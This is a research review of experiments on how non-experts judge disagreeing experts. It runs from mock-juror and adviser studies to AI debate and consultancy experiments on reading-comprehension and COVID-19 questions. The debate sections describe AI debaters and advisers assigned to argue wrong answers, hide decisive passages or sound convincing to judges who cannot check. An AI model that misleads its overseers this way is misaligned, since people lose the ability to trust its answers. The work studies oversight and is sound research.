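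By the same reasoning, a $1 penalty should deter only an expert who doubts that a lie would mislead more than one person. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore expected a gap to remain between higher and lower scorers, but the $1 penalty worked nearly as well as the large one. The 50% chance of a check was less reliable. People lost money on hard problems, where they had difficulty spotting lies that went unchecked. When the researchers added a $1 fine for experts caught lying, earnings rose to 43 cents on hard problems but fell to 35 cents on easy ones. There is no obvious reason a fine would reduce earnings on easy problems, so some of these figures are probably imprecise.

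Hearing reasons also helped the lower scorers, who earned 27 cents instead of 7. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap between the two groups, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This overstates the result for one version of the experiment, in which experts had to pay $1 each time they gave a reason. The gap there was 11 cents, hardly smaller than the statistically significant 12-cent gap when experts gave no reasons.

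The results for hard problems matter more to anyone who hopes that debate will help people judge questions they can't answer themselves. People earned 12 cents on these problems when the experts gave reasons and 13 when they didn't. The benefit of argument came entirely from problems that most people could solve on their own. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons on hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The $15 penalty raised earnings on hard problems to 40 cents. But the penalties and checks both relied on an experimenter who knew the answer, and most real disputes have no such person.

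### Whether jurors notice bad science

Jurors hear more than an expert's bare answer, so they have a chance to judge the quality of the evidence. *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes a study that tested this skill outside a trial. Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues asked 20 first-year psychology students and 20 trained psychologists to pick out the weak arguments in two short texts about smoking and addiction. This took no specialist knowledge, since the weak arguments had faults such as circularity or contradiction. The psychologists spotted nearly 80% of the weak arguments and the students about 60%. The students more often relied on intuition or existing opinions, although they had been told not to.

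Noticing that testimony is weak does not always change a verdict. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, adults eligible for jury service each read one of three kinds of testimony. They rated research-based testimony as the strongest, but they also distinguished between the other two kinds, even though both rested only on clinicians' intuition. Their verdicts did not consistently follow their ratings.

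Jurors may also pay attention to the expert instead of the evidence. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* describes a study in which people relied on an expert's experience and background to decide how much weight to give the evidence, even when the expert's method was valid. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review, lists other influences, including the expert's gender, appearance, fee and how often the expert testifies. The fee and frequency of testimony could be relevant, because an expert who earns a living by testifying for one side has a reason to please that side, but the expert's appearance is not.

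Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, cite earlier experiments in which mock jurors were less likely to recognise flaws in an expert's science, and more likely to rely on the expert's credentials and pay, when the expert used complex terms. A well-qualified expert with a poor study could therefore benefit from being hard to understand.

In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, mock jurors heard one expert with strong research and another with weak research. A lawyer questioned the experts about matters such as their credentials. For half of the jurors, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research. These jurors were more likely to reach the verdict that the stronger research supported, because they became more sensitive to the difference in quality. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call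 *need for cognition*, were also more sensitive to this difference.

This is good evidence that jurors can understand a flaw once somebody points it out. It doesn't show that they can tell a real flaw from an invented one, because the extra questions exposed only genuine weaknesses, whereas a lawyer in a real trial would attack the stronger expert too. Cross-examination also doesn't always have an effect. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) found that it did not appear to change verdicts in a case that depended on whether a bullet came from the defendant's gun.

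### Seeing flaws or doubting everyone

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court described opposing expert testimony as an effective safeguard against junk science. For this to be true, an opposing expert has to help jurors tell flawed research from sound research, not just make them trust both less. Suppose 70% of jurors believe an expert whether the expert's research is sound or flawed. If the opponent teaches them to see flaws, 70% might still believe the sound research while only 30% believe the flawed research. If the opponent just makes them doubtful, belief might fall to 50% in both cases. An experiment that used only flawed research would show a fall either way, so the opposing testimony would look like a success even if it had only made jurors more doubtful.

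Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that earlier research had cast doubt on the Court's assumption. In that research, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's methods varied. They read either no reply, standard testimony from a prosecution expert, or testimony from a prosecution expert who directly addressed the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. They convicted more often, which means the defence expert had lost influence, but they did so whether or not the defence expert's research was valid. Testimony that addressed the methods worked no better than standard testimony.

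Expert testimony about false confessions has a similar problem. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes an experiment in which such testimony made jurors less likely to convict, whether or not the police had pretended to have evidence against the suspect, a tactic that can produce false confessions. The jurors apparently became more suspicious of confessions in general.

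Newer experiments on forensic evidence show how much an opposing expert can change a verdict. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) presented a mock robbery trial to 1,716 adults. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, some heard a prosecution expert match the defendant's fingerprints, and the rest heard both that testimony and one of three replies from a defence expert. CSAFE, the research centre that funded the study, reports how many voted to convict in its summary, *Battling to a Draw* (2025).

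| Testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective | 58% |
| Defence expert finds the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defence expert finds that the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

In Mitchell and Garrett's study, the prosecution expert's testimony raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A defence expert who explained the weaknesses of the prosecution expert's method removed about a third of that increase, while one who simply contradicted the prosecution expert removed about 85%. This is discouraging if the aim is to educate jurors, because a dishonest expert can contradict an opponent as easily as an honest one can. The study didn't vary whether the prosecution's evidence was sound, so it shows that the defence expert persuaded jurors but not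 that their verdicts became more accurate.

CSAFE reports that jurors who most disliked letting guilty people go free were less likely to side with the defence expert, except when that expert ruled the defendant out.

Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) studied the same question with firearms evidence in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*. Most participants were willing to convict after hearing only the prosecution's firearms examiner, but a defence expert significantly reduced guilty verdicts. Participants also came to see firearms examination in general as less reliable. Whether these changes are an improvement depends on how reliable firearms examination is, which the participants' verdicts do not measure.

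Salerno and colleagues' result may be more hopeful because their jurors could compare strong and weak research directly. The jurors heard both in the same trial, and the questions identified what was wrong with the weak research. Someone who hears only that a method has problems has no better method to compare it with.

### Choosing the adviser who agrees with you

Outside court, people often choose which expert to listen to. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) gave 272 students at two British universities 11 multiple-choice economics questions on which at least 70% of a group of academic economists agreed. One question was about a merit-based scholarship that goes to 5% of applicants. If an undergraduate chosen at random applies, how likely is she to get it? The popular answer is 5%, but the correct answer is lower, because people who apply for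 such scholarships tend to be better students than average.

After answering each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. One, which the researchers called the Expert, gave the economists' answer with 85% probability (70% in a few sessions) and otherwise gave a wrong answer. The other, the Charlatan, always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of laypeople in Greece, which was correct on six of the 11 questions. Participants knew how accurate each adviser was overall but not which was which, and neither adviser gave reasons. They then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them. Participants playing for money would earn about £7.48 on average by choosing an 85% Expert and £4.80 by choosing the Charlatan.

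Only 15% of participants chose the Expert in the first experiment. Most seem to have picked the adviser who agreed with them more often. This was a reasonable strategy, because agreement would be a sign of expertise if the worse adviser's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own. A participant who got 47% of the questions right, which was the average, should agree with the Expert about 43% of the time and would agree with such an adviser only about 34% of the time. But the Charlatan made the same mistakes as everyone else, and the participants had no way of knowing this.

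In the second experiment, the researchers explained how the Charlatan chose its answers and said that an average of 63% of the people surveyed had given them. This should have reversed the strategy. Let *p* be the share of questions that a participant gets right. She and the Expert agree when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to choose the same one of three wrong answers:

chance of agreeing with the Expert = 0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)/3

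For this to be higher than 63%, she would have to get at least eight of the 11 questions right. The typical participant in the second experiment thought she had got six right. So by her own estimate, she should have distrusted the adviser who agreed with her more often. But only 28% of participants chose the Expert, and the difference from the first experiment was not statistically significant.

The participants then went through the questions again, learning the right answer each time and switching advisers whenever they wanted. By the last question, 46% in the first experiment and 52% in the second were using the Expert. An ideal reasoner who started with no preference would have chosen the Expert 70% to 75% of the time. Alysandratos and colleagues could explain most of the choices by assuming that people counted each adviser's correct answers but added about 0.6 of an answer to the count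 of the adviser they had originally chosen.

The feedback was less helpful than it sounds because it showed only how the participant's current adviser had answered, and she had to remember what the other one had said. The experiment also used questions on which popular opinion was often wrong. The same Charlatan would be a good adviser on subjects where most people are right.

### One expert from each side

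A layperson who distrusts her own opinion can ask what most experts think. Journalists sometimes make this harder by quoting one expert from each side when nearly all experts agree, a practice that critics call *false balance*. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether the practice misleads people even when they know exactly how many experts are on each side.

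Each of 393 Americans saw one economic claim and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had responded to it. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

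The comments made people think experts agreed less on claims where agreement was high, but had little effect on their view of claims that divided experts. People who read the comments were also less inclined to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. In the version that made people pay attention to the comments, they estimated an average score of 84 out of 100 for well-reviewed films, compared with 89 among people who saw only the table. The two groups' estimates for mediocre films hardly differed.

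These effects are modest, and people could still easily tell a consensus from a split. But the numbers were on the screen, which made the distortion unusually easy to resist. Koehler suggests several possible causes. People may not allow for the dissenting comment having been picked because it was unusual, or they may simplify the dispute into two equal camps. The conflict itself may also make them feel uncertain.

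A debate has one advocate on each side whether experts divide 93 to 2 or 38 to 36. A judge who sees only the debate therefore misses useful evidence about how experts divide, and Koehler's results suggest that also giving the judge the numbers would only partly make up for this. He asked people how much the experts agreed, not which side was right, so his results don't show how many judges would reach the wrong verdict.

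### Which signs of expertise deserve trust

In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists Is More Credible*, Johnson (2022) asked 534 Americans how they would decide between scientists who disagree. Each person read about a dispute over dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology and rated 22 possible cues. Johnson based his main analysis on the roughly 345 people who mostly distinguished between the rating scales.

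They thought the best cues were the scientists' experience and whether they had advanced degrees in a relevant field. People who took an interest in scientific disputes also valued control groups, replication by independent researchers, and a record of having been right before. Whether the scientists could profit from their position and whether they were American were rated among the worst cues. The proportion of scientists on each side ranked in between. People may not know what influences them, but Johnson mentions experiments on eight of these cues in which the ones people rated highly also tended to affect their choices more.

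Goldman recommended that novices consider five kinds of evidence, including the experts' interests. Johnson suggests that his respondents may have dismissed interests because they assumed that both sides had something to gain. The experiments support Goldman on this point. When Boudreau and McCubbins made lying unprofitable and made sure that everyone knew it, the lower scorers' earnings rose from 7 cents to 35, even though this required no understanding of the subject. However, the improvement came from giving both experts a reason to be honest, not from participants working out which expert was biased. Participants in the basic version knew that one expert wanted to mislead them, but this didn't help because they didn't know which one.

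Track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence, also helped somewhat. Over 11 questions, an 85% Expert would on average beat the Charlatan by more than three correct answers. People who saw the results moved towards the better adviser, but slowly. Few people who consult a real expert ever see 11 of that expert's answers marked.

The evidence for counting how many experts take each side is weaker. Koehler's participants understood the numbers reasonably well, but he did not test whether following the numbers leads to the truth, and Goldman's warning about experts who copy each other still applies. The Charlatan's answers were popular only with laypeople, which shows the danger of counting the wrong people.

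Goldman advised novices to notice which expert answers the other's points, even if they can't follow the answers. None of these experiments tested that advice separately, but they do suggest that arguments help when the audience can understand them, as on Boudreau and McCubbins' easy problems or when a lawyer exposed a specific flaw in a study.

Credentials are the cue whose popularity most exceeds the evidence for it. They can rule out an impostor, but two opposing experts usually both have them, and none of these experiments shows that the better-qualified of two real experts is more often right. Credentials may be more useful for persuading other people than for identifying the right expert. When Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors deliberated in groups, those who already favoured the stronger research were more persuasive if they also discussed the experts' credentials and other personal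 details. Jurors who favour the weaker research could try the same tactic when their expert has the more impressive credentials.

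## Debates about evidence the judge cannot see

Mock jurors usually have to take an expert's word for what a study found. AI researchers have tested debates about stories that only the debaters have read. The judge has slightly more to go on than a mock juror, because the debaters can show certified quotations from the story.

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them science fiction. For each question, the researchers keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

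### What a quotation lets the judge check

One debate that Michael and colleagues published is about why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in a spy story called "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The honest debater argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, while the dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a strong quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved from 50% to 70% in favour of the wrong answer. The honest debater had quoted a later passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents, who complained that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. When the judge asked whether this was Pashkov, the honest debater found a line in which Pashkov gives his size as "short and fat". When the judge asked how the framing worked, the same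 debater quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge had also pressed the dishonest debater for the full text of the sale, which included Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge finished 99% confident in the right answer.

All of these quotations were genuine, including the misleading one, so checking them could not settle the question by itself. But it gave the judge a set of fixed facts, and the judge could ask which answer explained them all. The software also showed where in the story each quotation came from. The judge noticed that the honest debater's evidence all came after the sale and that the dishonest debater had not disputed it.

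A judge who sees a genuine quotation still can't tell from it whether a passage elsewhere contradicts it. A different judge considered the same question in a consultancy, with an adviser who defended the wrong answer. The judge suspected the adviser was hiding something, asked what the other side would quote, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The adviser cooperated and even mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but never quoted the passage in which Pashkov plants the invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples show how an opponent can help but not how often one does.

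### Early experiments that found no benefit

The first experiments of this kind were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question and, unlike the judges in later experiments, could look at the story during that time.

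About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both people in a hurry and people who had read the whole story. On those questions, workers who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the extracts and 71.7% for those who saw the extracts and the arguments. The extracts seem to have helped, but the arguments added nothing.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by hiring writers to produce counter-arguments. The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a trial run, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could say that they were unsure. With the story and extracts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time. The figure was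 72.8% for those who also read the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

Many people may have ignored the arguments. In a survey after the first experiment, 21 of 91 workers said they had distrusted the arguments and stopped using them. This was sensible, because they knew that one of the two arguments was false and they could search the story themselves.

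### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to hear more. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% confident scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The formula therefore rewards judges for stating their real confidence. The small charge for each round stops them from asking for quotations until they have read most of the story.

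Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultancies were so slow and misleading that the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

The ten-point gap is not very secure. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the study, when the group of participants had changed. The gap was still statistically significant, but only just, after they adjusted for differences between judges.

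When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did not help judges, who were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 provided less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them to choose the wrong answer, but 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Because judges could already spot most of its false arguments, an opponent had little to add.

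### More persuasive AI debaters

AI debaters soon did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. To make its speeches more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each, and a second model that could not see the story chose the most convincing one. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per speech, or 300 for an adviser in a consultancy.

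The table gives judge accuracy in the experiments that hid the whole story.

| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

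An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the gap between ignorance and full access a procedure closes:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with the procedure − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

By this measure, debate closed about 62% of the gap for the AI judge, and consultancy about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether better debaters lead judges towards the truth or away from it. They ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters of varying strength and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. All the debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the strongest debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive, but in consultancy they were less accurate with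 a more persuasive adviser.

People judged fewer kinds of debater, but their results showed the same trend. They were right in 86% to 92% of debates across the experiments with GPT-4 models, and less often when two weaker models argued.

This result is encouraging for anyone who worries that debate rewards clever lying, but "more persuasive" mostly meant choosing the best of several drafts. The developers had also trained all the models to be honest, and none had learned deception from winning thousands of debates. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker relationship between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy when they included other kinds of questions.

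### Where judges went wrong

Both groups of researchers read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes. The table shows the percentage of mistaken verdicts to which each cause contributed. Many had more than one cause.

| Cause | Michael: debate | Michael: consultancy | Khan: debate | Khan: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence badly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
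| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 52 | – | 74 |
| Judge missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| False intuition misled the judge | 29 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21 | 0 | 26 | – |

The most common problem in debate was that the honest side overlooked a passage that would have won the argument. In consultancy, the adviser hid such a passage and the judge could not find out. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters will miss less, while consultancy should get worse, because dishonest advisers will hide more. Some of the judges' own mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the argument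 that had convinced them.

The prediction about skill is less certain than the table suggests. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 mistaken verdicts from each procedure, so 46% means about 11 debates. More importantly, an analysis of mistaken verdicts can reveal only the opportunities the honest side missed. If a dishonest debater overlooked a clever lie, the judge probably reached the right answer, so the debate was left out of the table. As Michael and colleagues point out, such oversights are hard to identify because someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether it would have worked.

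### Why the results differ

The most likely reason Parrish and colleagues found no benefit is that their judges could look at the story. Help is more useful to people who know less, and those judges were already right about three-quarters of the time with only the story and extracts, compared with 60% for people without help in Khan and colleagues' study. Michael and colleagues add that people who could skim the story may have paid little attention to the arguments about it.

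They also think the length of the debates mattered. Parrish and colleagues' writers knew the exchange would end after one or two turns, so they could make a claim without having to defend it. When the judge can always ask for another round, a liar has to expect a reply. This is plausible, but Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and some weaker judges became less accurate when the debate continued.

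The judge's questions seem to matter less than the exchange about Pashkov suggests. Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript. The debaters may have covered the main points without being asked. Questions could still help when a judge has misunderstood something, as the layperson did in Irving and Askell's debate about complexity classes.

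The earlier experiments also provided genuine extracts, so quotation can't explain why they failed. But both lines of research suggest that judges learn more from the extracts than from the debaters' own words. Khan and colleagues had an AI judge read debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting debaters write any prose helped the dishonest side. The quotation-only debates resemble Irving and colleagues' game with handwritten digits, where nobody could falsify the evidence.

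Debaters' skill probably explains why GPT-4 failed in 2023 and GPT-4-Turbo did well a few months later. The newer model used quotations better, and choosing among 16 drafts improved its debating further. That selection may not be essential, since *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reports that debate helped with models that nobody had optimised for persuasion. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the earlier failures, because Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of their arguments from 1 to 10 and the average was above 7.

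Several of these things changed at once between the studies, so their separate effects are uncertain. The evidence is strongest that the judge's access to the story matters, because it also predicts results on other tasks.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Michael and colleagues made their advisers wrong half the time so that judges would start with even odds in both debates and consultancies. Most real advisers are wrong far less often, but the researchers also wanted to represent the worst case of training an AI model on human approval, in which the model has learned to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

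The adviser's error rate makes a large difference to the comparison. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 60% of the sessions in which a human adviser defended the wrong answer. For overall accuracy to be 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the right answer, assuming that the two kinds of session were equally common. If an adviser is right a share *h* of the time and judges behave in the same way, then

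judge accuracy = 0.88*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*)

This reaches 84%, the judges' accuracy with debate, when *h* is about 0.86. An adviser who was right six times out of seven would therefore leave judges as accurate as a debate did. But a judge who always believed this adviser would do slightly better, at 86%. With a mostly reliable adviser, the judge is useful only for catching the occasional wrong answer, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the judge does this.

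Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate. In both, an AI model defends the answer it thinks is right, but in open debate an opponent defends the other answer. On questions about a text hidden from the judges, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges in open consultancy believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Compared with them, judges in open debate were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

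Because most of the adviser's choices were correct, open consultancy was still more accurate overall on hidden-text questions, so the objection is right about average accuracy. Debate has the advantage when the main concern is an adviser's errors, and this advantage matters most if developers use the verdicts to train the adviser.

### How much the quotation checker does

A judge who knows which quotations are genuine avoids one of the hardest parts of assessing experts. Khan and colleagues say that without the software that checks quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, even though they had been instructed not to.

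The checker does not explain debate's lead over consultancy, because judges had it in both. Michael and colleagues' human advisers quoted more new text per round than their debaters did, about 400 characters compared with 360, but judges still did worse with advisers. These judges lacked someone to quote the passages that the adviser had left out. Debate may still need a checker, even if the checker alone is not enough.

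Khan and colleagues reply that useful debates would rely on whatever evidence a field can verify, so debaters could cite trusted publications, simulations or experimental data. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters run computer programs and propose experiments for the judge to carry out. These tools would extend the method to many practical questions, but they would help less where experts rely on having seen thousands of cases and can't point to a short passage that explains their judgement. For example, a radiologist may be right that a shadow on a scan looks wrong but be unable to quote anything that proves it.

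### When nothing is hidden

The most serious objection is that these judges could have understood the text if they had been allowed to read it. Michael and colleagues accept that their results may not hold when debaters instead have an advantage in reasoning ability, and Khan and colleagues had already seen signs that debate might not help in such cases. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than it could without debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates either.

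Models assigned to defend a wrong answer to a mathematics question often conceded when the answer was hard to make plausible, which would make the procedure look better than it was. Khan and colleagues recommend hidden-text questions partly because a long story contains enough ambiguous passages for a debater to build a case for almost any answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested the objection on a much larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets involved a text hidden from the judge. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and the interpretation of images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and it and three other models acted as judges.

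With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Even so, all the judges did better when they could read the text for themselves. The results changed when nothing was hidden and the questions consisted only of words:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
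| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy on these questions, but not reliably better than when they reasoned on their own. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters of equal ability. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the two judges of intermediate ability the most informative, and debate gave them little or no benefit.

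They suggest that the comparison was unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge arguments. Training the judges might help. The models they used are also several generations old. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer models on code and logic problems and found that debate did improve on the alternatives once the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when it judged arguments by the slightly stronger Opus 4.6. This result and Gemma 7B's failure both fit Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold.

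Results from AI judges may not apply to people, who were more accurate than AI judges in every procedure Khan and colleagues tried. People also did better after debate than after consultancy in studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, which used questions about real science instead of a story hidden from the judge. However, many of the judges in those studies already had opinions when they began.

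## Judges who already believe the wrong answer

A judge who already believes the wrong answer may think badly of the honest debater's case simply because of its conclusion. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two short reports on whether it deters murder. One report compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers invented both reports and varied which method appeared to show that the penalty deters murder.

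Students thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, students on each side said their views had become stronger, so by their own account the same mixed evidence had moved them further apart.

### How much agreement is worth

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people how strongly they believed eight claims, then had them rate good and bad arguments of the kind found on social media. People's ratings depended more on whether they already agreed than on how good the argument was. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), 840 British adults showed the same bias when they rated identical arguments about immigration.

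In a replication listed in FORRT's database of repeated studies as *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, people preferred arguments they agreed with but still rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority. In one analysis in Deans-Browne and Singmann's *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

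A judge can recognise the better argument and still choose the wrong side. Suppose a judge gives the honest argument two more points than its rival for quality, and gives three points to whichever side agrees with the judge's existing opinion. The honest side wins by five points if the judge starts with the right answer, but loses by one if the judge starts with the wrong one.

It can be reasonable to trust evidence more when it agrees with what you already believe. A doctor who reads a study claiming that smoking is harmless should doubt the study before she changes her advice. Even a judge who reasons perfectly may choose the wrong answer after a good debate. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. The honest side then argues so well that the judge thinks the debate was three times as likely to go this way if that answer is true as if it is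 false. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The judge's confidence in the true answer has more than doubled, but the judge still chooses the false one, so an experiment that counts only verdicts would show no progress.

### COVID-19 and climate change

To find judges with firm opinions, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 34 who shared the mainstream scientific view and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with most judges assessing several claims. In each debate, GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, using sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question either debater.

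The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, but the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. The final version of the paper adds claims about climate change, and in it Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point lead was for COVID-19 claims, so the lead was evidently smaller for climate claims.

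The sceptics started almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so they are a poor stand-in for people who start with the wrong answer. Their accuracy was similar because the claims were narrow. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. Someone who believes in masks might reject this true claim because it sounds like a criticism of masks, while a sceptic might readily accept it.

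The judges who were wrong about the particular claim are more informative. Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions, in both debate and consultancy. Debate did better in this group only because judges abandoned correct answers less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where nobody contradicted an adviser who argued for a falsehood.

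Judges were harder to correct when they were confident in the wrong answer. Among those who began wrong, 61.5% of judges who were no more than 40% confident had the right answer after a debate, compared with 33.3% of judges who were at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident judges, although the difference from debate could easily be chance. So there is no sign that debate is especially good at changing a confident judge's mind.

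Distrust of the AI may have protected the sceptics from bad advice in consultancy. When an adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, 60.5% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39.1% of sceptics. But when the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, sceptics changed their minds almost as often as mainstream judges did (72.1% against 77.5%). These figures are rough, because each comes from only 40 to 76 sessions. They suggest that the sceptics may have been better than the mainstream judges at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more stubborn.

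Judges were also less overconfident after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

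### Science that few people know

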